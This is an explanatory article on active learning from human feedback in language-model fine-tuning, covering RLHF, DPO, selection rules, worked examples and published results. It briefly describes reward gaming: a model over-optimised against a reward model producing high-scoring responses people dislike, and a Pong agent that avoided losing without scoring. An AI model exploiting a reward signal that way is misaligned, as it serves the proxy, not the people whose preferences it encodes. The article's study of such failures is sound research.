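# Active learning from human feedback in language model fine-tuning: choosing what to ask, and the risk of feedback loops

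## What does it mean for a language model to choose its own training questions?

Active learning from human feedback is a way of fine-tuning a language model in which an algorithm picks the examples that people judge, instead of drawing them at random. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already produce text, to change how it behaves, such as making it follow instructions or invent fewer facts. In much of this training, people mark the better of a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers of that kind. Because people's time is expensive and a model can produce millions of candidate answers, any training project has to choose the few that people will see.

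Active learning uses a formula to choose which questions to ask people, in the hope that well-chosen questions teach the model more per answer than random ones. Training on people's answers also risks creating a feedback loop, whether or not an algorithm picks the questions. When a company trains a model on its users' answers, and then trains the next version on their reactions to that model, the preferences of whoever responds can grow stronger with each round.

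### From a human choice to a trained model

Each comparison used for training consists of one prompt, two responses, and a person's judgement of which response is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of several language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and recent sources are worth checking. The person preferred the second answer. We can't tell from this label alone whether the name or the polite caveat decided the choice, and a training run would need many more labels to separate the two.

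Researchers collect comparisons because many people who could not write an ideal answer can still tell which of two answers is better.

The best-known method for using these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per set. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people will like the response. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them without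 any human judgement, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The reward model turns choices into scores by way of a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

P(person prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

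When the scores are equal, the gap is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the formula predicts a 50% preference. When the gap is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the formula predicts 1/1.135, or about 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 103.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the model gives A an 88% chance of being picked, the scores barely move when the person picks A, and the correction is about seven times as strong when the person picks B. A choice that the model already rated as likely changes it little, which is much of the reason for selecting which questions to ask.

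A reward model only approximates human preferences, and it is most reliable on text similar to what it was trained on. A language model trained too hard against it can start producing responses that score well but that people dislike. RLHF therefore includes a regularisation penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. Training maximises the score minus β times the model's distance from the reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

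Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of a high score minus a penalty. Mathematically, the best model for that goal takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(score/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning the equation round gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

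score of a response = β × log(its probability under the trained model / its probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting formula fits the language model directly to people's choices. For example, if β = 1 and training has made response A four times as likely and response B half as likely as they were under the reference model, the implied odds that a person prefers A are 8 to 1, or about 89%.

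DPO is simpler to run than RLHF because it needs neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model. The lack of a reward model is a drawback for active learning, though, because a pipeline built on DPO alone has to use the language model's own probabilities to work out which comparisons are worth a person's time.

### The active learning loop

In the standard form of either method the comparisons come first and the training afterwards. A laboratory gathers its dataset, closes it, and fits the model. Active learning alternates between the two. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, set out a version for DPO that shows the loop in its plainest form:

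1. Draw a large batch of prompts at random, and have the current version of the model write two responses to each.
2. Score every prompt and its responses with a selection rule, a formula that estimates how useful an answer would be. (The literature calls it an acquisition function.)
3. Keep the highest-scoring comparisons and ask for a judgement on those alone.
4. Fine-tune the model on all the answers gathered so far.
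5. Return to the first step with the updated model, and stop when the budget for answers runs out.

The responses here are on-policy, which means the current version of the model wrote them. Once the model stops making a certain kind of mistake, people therefore stop seeing that mistake in the questions. In each round of the main experiments, Muldrew and colleagues went back to the original weights and retrained on the whole collection. This wastes computing time, but they accepted it because they assumed that labels cost more than computation.

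In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a 9-billion-parameter model write sixteen responses to each prompt and used a selection rule to pick one of the 120 possible pairs. One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in lettuce, cucumbers and berries was negative or positive in sentiment. The rule ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative. A person's choice between the latter two bears on which answer is right, whereas a choice between the former two reveals at most a preference in wording. The rankings change during training, because a pair becomes less informative once the reward model has learned which response people will favour.

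When a language model is said to choose its own training questions, this usually means that a training pipeline selects comparisons. The language model writes candidate responses, a program computes scores, and a person sees a prompt with two responses and is asked, as usual, which is better. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) calls a prompt with its two responses a "query". This differs from a chatbot asking "do you mean Paris in France or Paris in Texas?", because the chatbot needs the reply to continue the conversation. The model being trained may not even take part in the selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline built at ETH Zurich, a pool of 30 openly available models writes the candidates and a reward model guides the choice of pair, while the model that later learns from the comparisons plays no part in picking them.

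### Which prompt, which pair, which person

The word "question" covers several decisions, and pipelines differ in how many of them they hand to the algorithm.

Asghari and colleagues took their prompts in a fixed random order and used the selection rule only to choose the two responses. Melikidze and colleagues did the same with their own prompt collections, and both groups list the choice of prompts as future work. Muldrew and colleagues instead had their model write just one pair of responses per prompt, then used the rule to select which prompts, with their pairs, to send for judgement. The method in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) also selects prompts, favouring regions that the data collected so far covers thinly.

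A pipeline that chooses only pairs uses one judgement on every prompt, even when all sixteen responses are equally good. Choosing prompts lets a pipeline skip these, but it may also skip whole subjects if the rule scores them low, and the finished model will then have learned nothing about what people want in those subjects.

The last decision is whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a reliability number and multiply the score gap by it before applying Bradley–Terry. At a gap of 2, an annotator with reliability 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, one with reliability 0.5 does so about 73% of the time, and one with reliability 0 chooses at random. A selection rule can then score each pairing of a comparison with an available annotator. The experiments of Asghari, Melikidze and Muldrew did not need this, because each used a single machine judge for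 every comparison.

### Two reasons for not knowing the answer

Many rules select comparisons whose outcome is hard to predict. An outcome can be hard to predict for two different reasons, and only one of them justifies asking for feedback.

A waiter doesn't know whether a new customer will order tea or coffee, so his best guess is 50–50. After a week he knows that she always orders tea. Another customer has come in every morning for a year and orders tea about half the time and coffee the rest, with no pattern that the waiter can find. His best guess for this man is also 50–50, and another year will not improve it. The waiter's doubt about the new customer is model uncertainty (technically, epistemic uncertainty), which more data removes. His doubt about the regular customer is label noise (aleatoric uncertainty), which remains however much data he collects.

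A reward model that predicts 50% may not know which response people prefer, or it may have learned that the choice is a toss-up. The usual way to tell is to train an ensemble, which is several versions of the model that differ in their random starting points or in the data they saw. If half of them give response A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50%, but some of them must be badly wrong, and a human answer will help to show which. If they all predict 50%, they agree that the choice is a toss-up, and an answer will change little. The variance of the predictions is 0.16 in the first case and zero in the second. Asghari and colleagues built an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of one shared large network and chose to ask about the pair of responses on which the predictions varied most.

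Label noise is substantial in this field. When Ouyang and colleagues checked their trained contractors against one another, the contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so two people with the same instructions gave different answers on more than a quarter of comparisons. Some of that disagreement is surely carelessness, and some is probably stable differences in taste, which look like noise only when the model has no information about who is answering.

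### Who gives the answers

The answers come from paid annotators, ordinary users, or simulated labellers, which are models that stand in for people. Results from one source may not hold for another.

The classic case is paid annotators, such as the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Paid annotators answer more or less whatever a pipeline sends them. But most of the InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values at large.

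Users know what they meant by their own prompts, and their answers are cheap to collect. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites spam flags on unwanted emails and five-star film ratings as labels that people provide for free. But users choose when to give ratings, and some do so far more often than others.

Most experiments on choosing questions use simulated labellers, for reasons Muldrew and colleagues explain. They wanted to repeat their experiment across datasets, models, selection rules and random seeds, and every run produced new responses that no existing dataset had labels for. Paying people to judge them all was impractical, so they used GPT-4. Before choosing it, they had GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 each judge 50 comparisons twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times in more than 90% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in only about 60%.

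ETH Zurich's simulated labeller is instead a language model that marks each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. The response with the higher average is preferred. Google DeepMind's is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses, uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the gap between the scores into the probability of preferring each one, and draws its answer at random with that probability, so its answers contain label noise by design.

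Even so, a simulated labeller is easier to learn from than real people, because it always replies and has one set of preferences. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the same simulator supplied the training answers and judged the results. Success was measured by the win rate, which is how often the simulator preferred the trained model's response to a reference model's. The experiments therefore directly measure how fast a pipeline learns that simulator's preferences. Asghari and colleagues argue that the result is likely to carry over to people, because the simulator is much larger than the models being trained and its choices are correspondingly complex. That is a fair answer to the concern that the simulated task was too simple, but it does not address the concern that real people disagree with one another or do not reply.

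### Where the idea came from

Active learning is much older than language models. Statisticians have long studied how to choose the most informative experiments, a field called optimal experimental design, and machine learning took up the same problem. Settles illustrates the appeal with a toy example in which a program has to learn the line between two overlapping groups of points, 400 in total. The program classified 70% of the remaining points correctly when it was given labels for 30 random points, and 90% when it instead chose 30 points near its current best guess at the line.

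In 1992 Baum and Lang let a program invent its own images of handwritten characters for people to label, but many of the images were hybrids that no one could read. Researchers moved towards programs that pick from real examples, and Settles imagined that a program that composed its own questions about language might produce gibberish. Language models have since solved this problem, because people can read the text that the models write for them to judge.

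Present methods derive directly from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind. The learners were simulated robots and players of Atari games, not language models, and people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. Three processes ran in parallel: the learner practised against the current reward model, a selection step sent pairs of clips to a person, and the reward model trained on the person's answers. To select pairs, the researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show, and showed those on which the three models' predictions differed most. They also changed the Bradley–Terry model to allow for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

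The experiments showed that people can teach a machine by making comparisons. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and after 700 comparisons the robots performed nearly as well as when they were trained on the task's true score. The researchers taught one robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons of their own, made in less than an hour.

The evidence for choosing the questions was much weaker. When the researchers replaced the ensemble's choices with random ones, the effect varied by task, and they reported that in some tasks their selection method "actually impairs performance". They called the method a crude approximation. The answers in this test came from a simulated labeller, a program that knew the true score, which gave 700 answers per run on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games. A variant that asked all its questions at the start of training offered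 a clearer lesson. On the game Pong, it sometimes produced a player that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and that repeated the same volley endlessly.

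## How does a model decide which question to ask?

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the 2017 rule of asking about the cases where the reward models differ most, and some would lead to almost the opposite questions.

A small example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose a pipeline has an ensemble of four reward models and can collect one more human answer, on one of three candidate comparisons. For each comparison, each reward model predicts the probability that a person will prefer response A to response B.

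| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, the toss-up | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pair 2, the disputed pair | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Pair 3, the clear win | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

### The prediction nearest to 50%

Uncertainty sampling asks about the comparison whose outcome is hardest to predict. With two responses to choose from, that is the comparison with the smallest value of |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability that A wins. Ranking by entropy gives the same order. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits:

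H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.29 bits when p is 95%.

The rule takes little compute because it needs only one model and one number per comparison. In the example it discards the clear win, but it doesn't separate the toss-up from the disputed pair, since both average exactly 50%. A pipeline that breaks such ties at random will use half its questions on toss-ups and learn almost nothing from them.

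Uncertainty sampling ranks comparisons by their total uncertainty, which combines label noise with model uncertainty. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, explain when this is a problem. If the noise is about the same for every comparison, the ranking is close to one based on model uncertainty alone, and uncertainty sampling is good enough. In their data, human judgements of summaries, the noise varied widely and often outweighed the model uncertainty. They suspect that this is why uncertainty sampling did no better than random choice, although rules that try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty did no better in their tests either.

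### Where the reward models disagree

With an ensemble, the pipeline can score disagreement directly. The simplest measure is the variance of the predictions, which is their average squared distance from their mean. The variance is 0.0002 for both the toss-up and the clear win, and 0.141 for the disputed pair, so the pipeline asks about the disputed pair. Asghari and colleagues use this rule, and *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* calls it infomax.

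Mutual information is a close relative with a more exact meaning. It is the amount that the answer is expected to reveal about which reward model is right:

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

For the disputed pair, the average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The four models' predictions have entropies of 0.47, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.61 bits, or 0.54 on average, because each model is fairly confident. The difference is 0.46 bits. For the toss-up, both terms are almost exactly 1 bit, and the difference is about 0.0006 bits.

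What the 0.46 bits buy becomes visible when the answer arrives. Give the four models equal credence of 25% each, and suppose the person picks A in the disputed pair. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's credence by the probability it gave to that answer. Models 2 and 4, which predicted A, rise from 50% between them to 87.5%. After the same answer to the toss-up, no model's credence moves by more than one percentage point. (Real pipelines retrain the ensemble on the new answer instead of reweighting it, but the logic is the same.)

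Variance and mutual information usually pick the same top question but can rank the others differently. The toss-up and the clear win have equal variance, but the clear win has about five times as much mutual information, at about 0.003 bits. This is because a difference of two percentage points matters more when the probability is close to 0% or 100%. Moving from 95% to 97% cuts the chance of an upset by two fifths, while moving from 50% to 52% changes it very little.

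The choice of question also depends on which quantity's variance is measured. Liu and colleagues list the variance of the score gap, r(A) − r(B), as a common choice. The Bradley–Terry formula compresses large gaps into a narrow range of probabilities, so models that all predict a probability of about 95% can still have quite different score gaps. When the predictions are converted back into score gaps, their variance is 0.003 for the toss-up, 3.9 for the disputed pair and 0.10 for the clear win. A pipeline that could ask two questions would therefore ask about the clear win second, even though the models all predict the same answer.

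### Which responses might be the best

Disagreement rules treat every error in the reward model as equally worth fixing. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* points out the waste in this: a pipeline can go on refining the score of a response that earlier answers have already shown to be poor. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, concentrates on responses that may turn out to be the best. A program draws one member of the ensemble at random and acts as if that member were right. Double Thompson sampling does so twice for each prompt:

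1. The language model writes a set of responses, 100 of them in the paper's experiments.
2. The program draws a reward model at random and takes the response with the highest score under it.
3. It draws again and takes the top response under the new draw. If this is the same response, it redraws, and after a fixed number of failures it picks a different response at random.

In the disputed pair, two reward models rank A first and two rank B first, so two randomly drawn models favor different responses half the time. In the clear win, all four rank A first, so B could be selected only through the random fallback. With a hundred candidates, a response that no reward model ranks first is almost never shown to a person. In the paper, double Thompson sampling learned faster than infomax.

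If the two responses in the toss-up are the best on offer, the draws will keep selecting one or the other, and the pipeline will keep requesting comparisons between them even though earlier feedback already shows that people are evenly split. This does no harm to someone who only wants good responses, since either one will do, but it slows the training of a reward model.

### Fifty copies of one question

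Pipelines usually choose questions in batches, because people work in parallel and retraining after every answer is slow. Any rule that scores each question separately can then fill a batch with near-duplicates. Suppose the pool holds fifty rewordings of the prompt behind the disputed pair. Each scores about 0.46 bits, so all fifty go into the batch, even though answers to a few would have settled the rest. A program could in principle compute the joint information in each possible batch, but there are far too many batches to compare.

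BAL-PM, the method in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, adds a second term to the score:

score = mutual information + β × entropy of the chosen prompts, including this one

The β here sets how much variety counts and is unrelated to the β in DPO. Entropy measures how widely the chosen prompts are spread. To estimate it, the program turns each prompt into a list of numbers from the language model's last layer, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. It then measures the distance from each prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole collection, and counts how many prompts within that distance are already in the training set or the batch. A prompt scores well if its neighbours are far away and few of them have been picked.

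The program updates these counts after every pick, which takes very little computation, but recomputes the mutual information only once the batch is complete. Once one rewording is in the batch, the other forty-nine score lower. The variety term needs no human answers, so it works from the first round, when the ensemble has been trained on too little data for its disagreements to be very informative. However, a prompt may be isolated because it is garbled or irrelevant, so the weight β has to keep such prompts from crowding out useful questions.

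### Designing the questions like an experiment

Optimal experimental design arrives at variety by a different route. It begins with a simplified reward model in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights are what the pipeline has to learn. If d is the list of differences between the features of response A and those of response B, the comparison contributes this much Fisher information about the weights:

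I = p × (1 − p) × d dᵀ

The matrix d dᵀ records which weights the comparison bears on and how strongly. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and 0.0475 for one of 95%, so for the same difference in features, an answer about the clear win gives about a fifth as much information as an answer about the toss-up. The toss-up and the disputed pair have the same factor, but they differ in whether d points in a direction that earlier questions have neglected.

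D-optimality chooses the questions that maximise the determinant of the summed information matrices, which is equivalent to minimising the volume of the region of plausible weights. Suppose a reward model has two features, length and politeness. The pipeline has asked four questions about responses that differ only in length and one about responses that differ only in politeness, all with predictions near 50%. Apart from a constant, the determinant is 4 × 1 = 4. Another question about length would raise it to 5 × 1 = 5, and another about politeness would raise it to 4 × 2 = 8, so the next question is about politeness. G-optimality, the other classical criterion, makes the least precise prediction in the pool as precise as possible. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) also lists Active Reward Modeling, which applies Fisher information to comparisons between responses to different prompts.

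A large language model is not a weighted sum of a few features. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, get round this by using gradients as the features. The gradient of a response's score records how the score would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly. Their rule takes the difference g between the gradients of the two responses and computes

score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where V adds up g gᵀ for the comparisons chosen so far. With four past questions in one direction and one in another, V has entries of 4 and 1. A new question of unit length scores √(1/4) = 0.5 in the familiar direction and 1 in the neglected one.

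The score in ActiveDPO comes from the language model itself, through the DPO formula that turns its probabilities into rewards. Lin and colleagues argue that choosing questions with a separate reward model assumes every language model needs the same data. Their method takes a lot of computation because it uses gradients, which have as many entries as the model has parameters. To reduce this, they compute gradients only for a small set of add-on parameters and randomly compress the result to a fixed size, such as 8,192 numbers. They also rescale every gradient to the same magnitude, because longer texts tend to produce smaller gradients and the selection would otherwise favour short responses. The theory behind the score covers wide, fully connected networks, and they argue separately that it extends to the transformer networks that language models use.

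### Guarantees that depend on how hard the problem is

Classical design criteria look only at how uncertain each prediction is. This is the wrong target, as Zhao and Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), if the aim is to predict the winner of every comparison in a pool. An uncertain score gap does no harm when every plausible value of it has the same sign. Their practical rule therefore subtracts the size of the predicted gap:

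score = half-width of the confidence interval − |predicted gap|

In the example, we can use two standard deviations of the four models' score gaps in place of the half-width. The toss-up then scores 0.11 − 0, the disputed pair 3.96 − 0, and the clear win 0.63 − 2.99, or about −2.4. The disputed pair still comes first, the toss-up moves up to second, and the clear win drops to last because A wins even at the lowest plausible gap.

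Earlier theoretical guarantees covered the worst case, so they promised no more on an easy problem than on a hard one. Zhao and Jun proved a bound on the number of questions that adapts to the problem. Its main term is

ρ* = the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing up the questions, of the largest (variance of the predicted gap) / (true gap)²

Near-ties need more questions than comparisons with wide gaps. In their example, there are d unrelated comparisons, all with a true gap of 1 except one with a small gap ε. A rule based only on uncertainty spreads its questions evenly until the hardest case is settled, which takes a number of questions proportional to d/ε². Their method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method that is reliable on every such problem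 can do much better. If no true gap exceeds 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference, ρ* is within a factor of about 2.8 of the theoretical minimum.

The bound applies to a more elaborate algorithm than the one-line rule. In each round, it halves a threshold and drops every comparison whose predicted gap exceeds it. At the end, it asks people all the questions again, which few companies would pay for, and fits the final reward model to the new answers. It needs new answers because the underlying statistics do not hold for questions chosen using earlier ones.

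The aim itself is more debatable, because counting every comparison equally directs more questions to near-ties, where giving the slightly worse response does the user almost no harm. Showing with 95% confidence that people prefer one response 52% of the time, and not 50%, takes about 2,400 answers to that one comparison. No number of answers would settle an exact tie, so Zhao and Jun assume that exact ties never occur. They also acknowledge that how a reward model's accuracy carries over to the finished language model is an open question.

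### Where the predicted gap is large

Some rules choose pairs of answers where the model clearly favors one. Muldrew and colleagues choose questions for DPO in two steps, using only the language model's own probabilities in each.

The first step keeps the prompts on which the model's output is most varied. The program samples N responses to a prompt and computes

entropy of the prompt ≈ −(1/N) × sum of log(probability of each response)

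A request for the capital of France has low entropy because the model gives nearly all the probability to one short answer, while a request for a poem has high entropy. The formula adds up the logarithms over every token (a word or piece of a word), so prompts that call for long answers also tend to score higher. A model with high entropy on a prompt could answer in many ways, but it may already be right about which answers people prefer. The second step is meant to deal with that.

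For each remaining prompt, the model writes two responses, and the program keeps the pairs with the largest value of

|implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B|

where the implicit reward is the score that the DPO formula gives a response. If the language model's implicit predictions matched the averages in the example, the gap would be 0 for both the toss-up and the disputed pair and 2.9 for the clear win. Before any training, the language model is identical to its reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and this step has nothing to rank by.

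Later papers sometimes test different rules under the same name. *CoAct* (2026) uses the second step as a baseline but describes it as keeping the pairs with the lowest certainty, the reverse of the original. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random choice with a two-step rule inspired by the original.

The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduced also favor pairs with large gaps, but measure the gaps with an ensemble of reward models. The ensemble gives each response an average score r and a spread σ, and the plausible range runs from r − βσ to r + βσ. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each response from its range and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. The random draws give uncertain responses a chance of being selected, so the rule does not pick the same kind of pair every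 time.

DeltaUCB uses no randomness. It selects the pair with the highest plausible probability that one response beats the other, setting the better response at the top of its range and the worse one at the bottom. The choice therefore depends on β. If the spread of the score gap replaces the separate spreads of the two responses, then at β = 1 the best case for A is 88% in the disputed pair and 96% in the clear win, so the rule picks the clear win. At β = 2 the figures are 98% and 97%, so it picks the disputed pair. Melikidze and colleagues tried both values and found that 2 worked better for DPO and 1 for training reward models. A large-gap rule like this therefore still partly favors disagreement.

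### Why researchers defend opposite rules

Muldrew and colleagues justify choosing pairs with large gaps by the way DPO learns. In each update, DPO weights a comparison by the probability the current model gave to the losing response being preferred. If the model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred, the weight is 0.95 if the person picks B and 0.05 if they pick A. A comparison at 50% gets a weight of 0.5 either way. Asking about the pairs where the model is most confident should therefore expose its worst mistakes and produce the largest corrections.

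*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It assumes that the model usually ranks the two responses correctly, so confident predictions produce tiny updates and the comparisons with the smallest reward gaps are worth keeping.

Which side is right depends on how often confident predictions are wrong. If the model gives its favourite a probability p, and people agree with it a fraction c of the time, the average weight is

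c × (1 − p) + (1 − c) × p

If a model predicts with 95% confidence which response people will prefer, and they agree 95% of the time, the comparison's average weight is 0.095, far below the 0.5 for a toss-up. If they agree only half the time, the average is 0.5. It exceeds 0.5 only if the model's confident predictions are wrong more often than right. Muldrew and colleagues limit their argument to early training, when mistakes are common, but by this measure mistakes would have to outnumber correct predictions. The full size of an update also depends on how different the two responses are, which may favour pairs with large predicted gaps. The argument fits their main experiments only loosely, because each round restarted from the original model, which gives every comparison a weight of 0.5.

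The two positions are closer than they look, because Qi and colleagues select from comparisons that people have already judged. They define the gap as the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's and keep the comparisons with the lowest values, including negative ones. A confident mistake has a large negative gap, so they select it first. Muldrew and colleagues look for the same mistakes before people have judged the comparisons, so they also select many confident predictions that turn out to be correct. The method of Qi and colleagues reduces the amount of training data but not the number of human judgments needed.

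Melikidze and colleagues prefer large gaps for another reason. They think that pairing a good response with a bad one, even when the better one is obvious, gives a cleaner training signal than pairing two strong responses of similar quality. They compared the rules on the same set of about 60,000 prompts, with an AI judge supplying the answers. The table shows the judge's average scores, out of 5, for the winning and losing responses that each rule selected. It also shows how much the resulting data improved a language model trained with DPO, averaged over four benchmarks, and a reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. InfoMax here picks the pair with the widest plausible range for the probability that A wins. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's response is better.

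| Rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With DPO, the rules that produced wide quality gaps gained more than twice as much as random choice, while the two that selected for disagreement or for the best responses did worse than random. InfoMax mostly picked responses from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict, so DPO trained on pairs in which even the preferred response was mediocre. Double Thompson sampling picked excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good.

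The evidence is much weaker for reward models. InfoMax beat random choice by 0.019, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on this benchmark as noise. When they repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as with random pairs, although both methods had appeared to do better in the original runs. Their advantage with DPO persisted in the same repeats, at 0.114 and 0.101.

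DeltaQwen is the most revealing row because it had the best DPO result without asking the judge anything. When the gap between two responses is wide enough, the answer is predictable, so the value lies in the pair of texts and the human judgement adds almost nothing. The same comparison can therefore be uninformative for one model and useful to another. The ensemble already predicts the clear win with 95% confidence, so the answer would barely change the reward models. A language model about to start DPO has implicit rewards of zero for both responses, so the comparison pushes it strongly towards good text and away from bad. For DPO, a large-gap rule is closer to a way of selecting training material than a way of deciding what to ask people. The reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs was by far the worst in the table, which suggests that a reward model needs more variety than one repeated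 contrast provides.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* sorts the literature in a similar way. It groups the methods of Muldrew and Lin with those that tie selection to training the language model, and BAL-PM and Active Reward Modeling with those that aim to model preferences better. The second aim matters more in RLHF because errors in the reward model's scores directly affect the language model's behaviour.

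Large quality gaps can also be chosen only if the responses differ widely in quality. Melikidze and colleagues used a pool of 30 models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, so most prompts had both an excellent and a terrible answer. When they kept only the 15 largest models, the DPO results fell substantially, but a pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30. In an on-policy pipeline like that of Asghari and colleagues, all sixteen responses to a prompt come from the same model, so there may be no terrible answer among them.

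## How many human answers does choosing the questions save?

In published experiments, choosing the questions saved from about a third to more than nine tenths of the answers. The larger savings usually came partly from other improvements, and in nearly every experiment a machine gave the answers instead of a person.

### Twenty thousand answers in place of 200,000

Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not yet with RLHF, and trained it in four ways on up to 200,000 prompts. The Gemini-based simulator answered one question for each prompt.

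1. Offline RLHF collects all the answers first, using responses from the starting model. It then trains a reward model, and after that the language model.
2. Periodic RLHF pauses after every 25,600 answers and retrains both models from scratch on everything collected so far. The new language model writes the next set of responses.
3. Online RLHF adjusts both models slightly after every 64 answers. The current language model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the pipeline asks about two of them at random.
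4. Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but asks about the two responses on which an ensemble of 100 reward models disagrees most.

The simulator then compared each trained model with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 answers to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. According to the researchers, earlier work on active exploration had reported reducing the number of answers needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

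### A hundred opinions from one network

The ensemble's small networks and the large network they share form an epistemic neural network, which has an extra input that selects one of many versions of its score. When this input is 0, one small network converts the large network's output into an ordinary reward score. Each setting from 1 to 100 adds its own pair of small networks, one that keeps its random starting weights and one that learns from the answers.

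The trainable network learns to cancel the random output of the network paired with it, but only on responses like those in the training data. The hundred versions therefore agree on those responses and still differ on unfamiliar ones. The additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

### The affirmative nudge

Online training has a known weakness: after some number of batches, the model's win rate collapses. A pipeline can go back to an earlier copy of the model or learn more slowly, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies cost performance. They added a small constant, ε, to the signal that trains the language model:

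signal for response A = P(A is preferred to B) − 0.5 + ε

Suppose the reward model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred to B. Without ε, the signal is +0.4 for A and −0.4 for B, so training pushes A up as hard as it pushes B down. With ε at 0.05, an illustrative value, the signals are +0.45 and −0.35. Asghari and colleagues call the addition of ε an affirmative nudge, and the win rate did not collapse when they used it.

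The evidence for the nudge is experimental, not theoretical. One plausible reason it helps is that the model wrote both responses. If training lowers the probability of the rejected response as strongly as it raises that of the preferred one, it can shift probability from sensible text to text that the model would never have written. The nudge slightly favours what the model already writes.

### How much of the saving comes from the questions?

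The tenfold figure compares information-directed exploration with offline RLHF, and choosing which pairs to ask about is only one of the differences between them. Information-directed exploration also learns from fresh responses, updates continually and uses the nudge.

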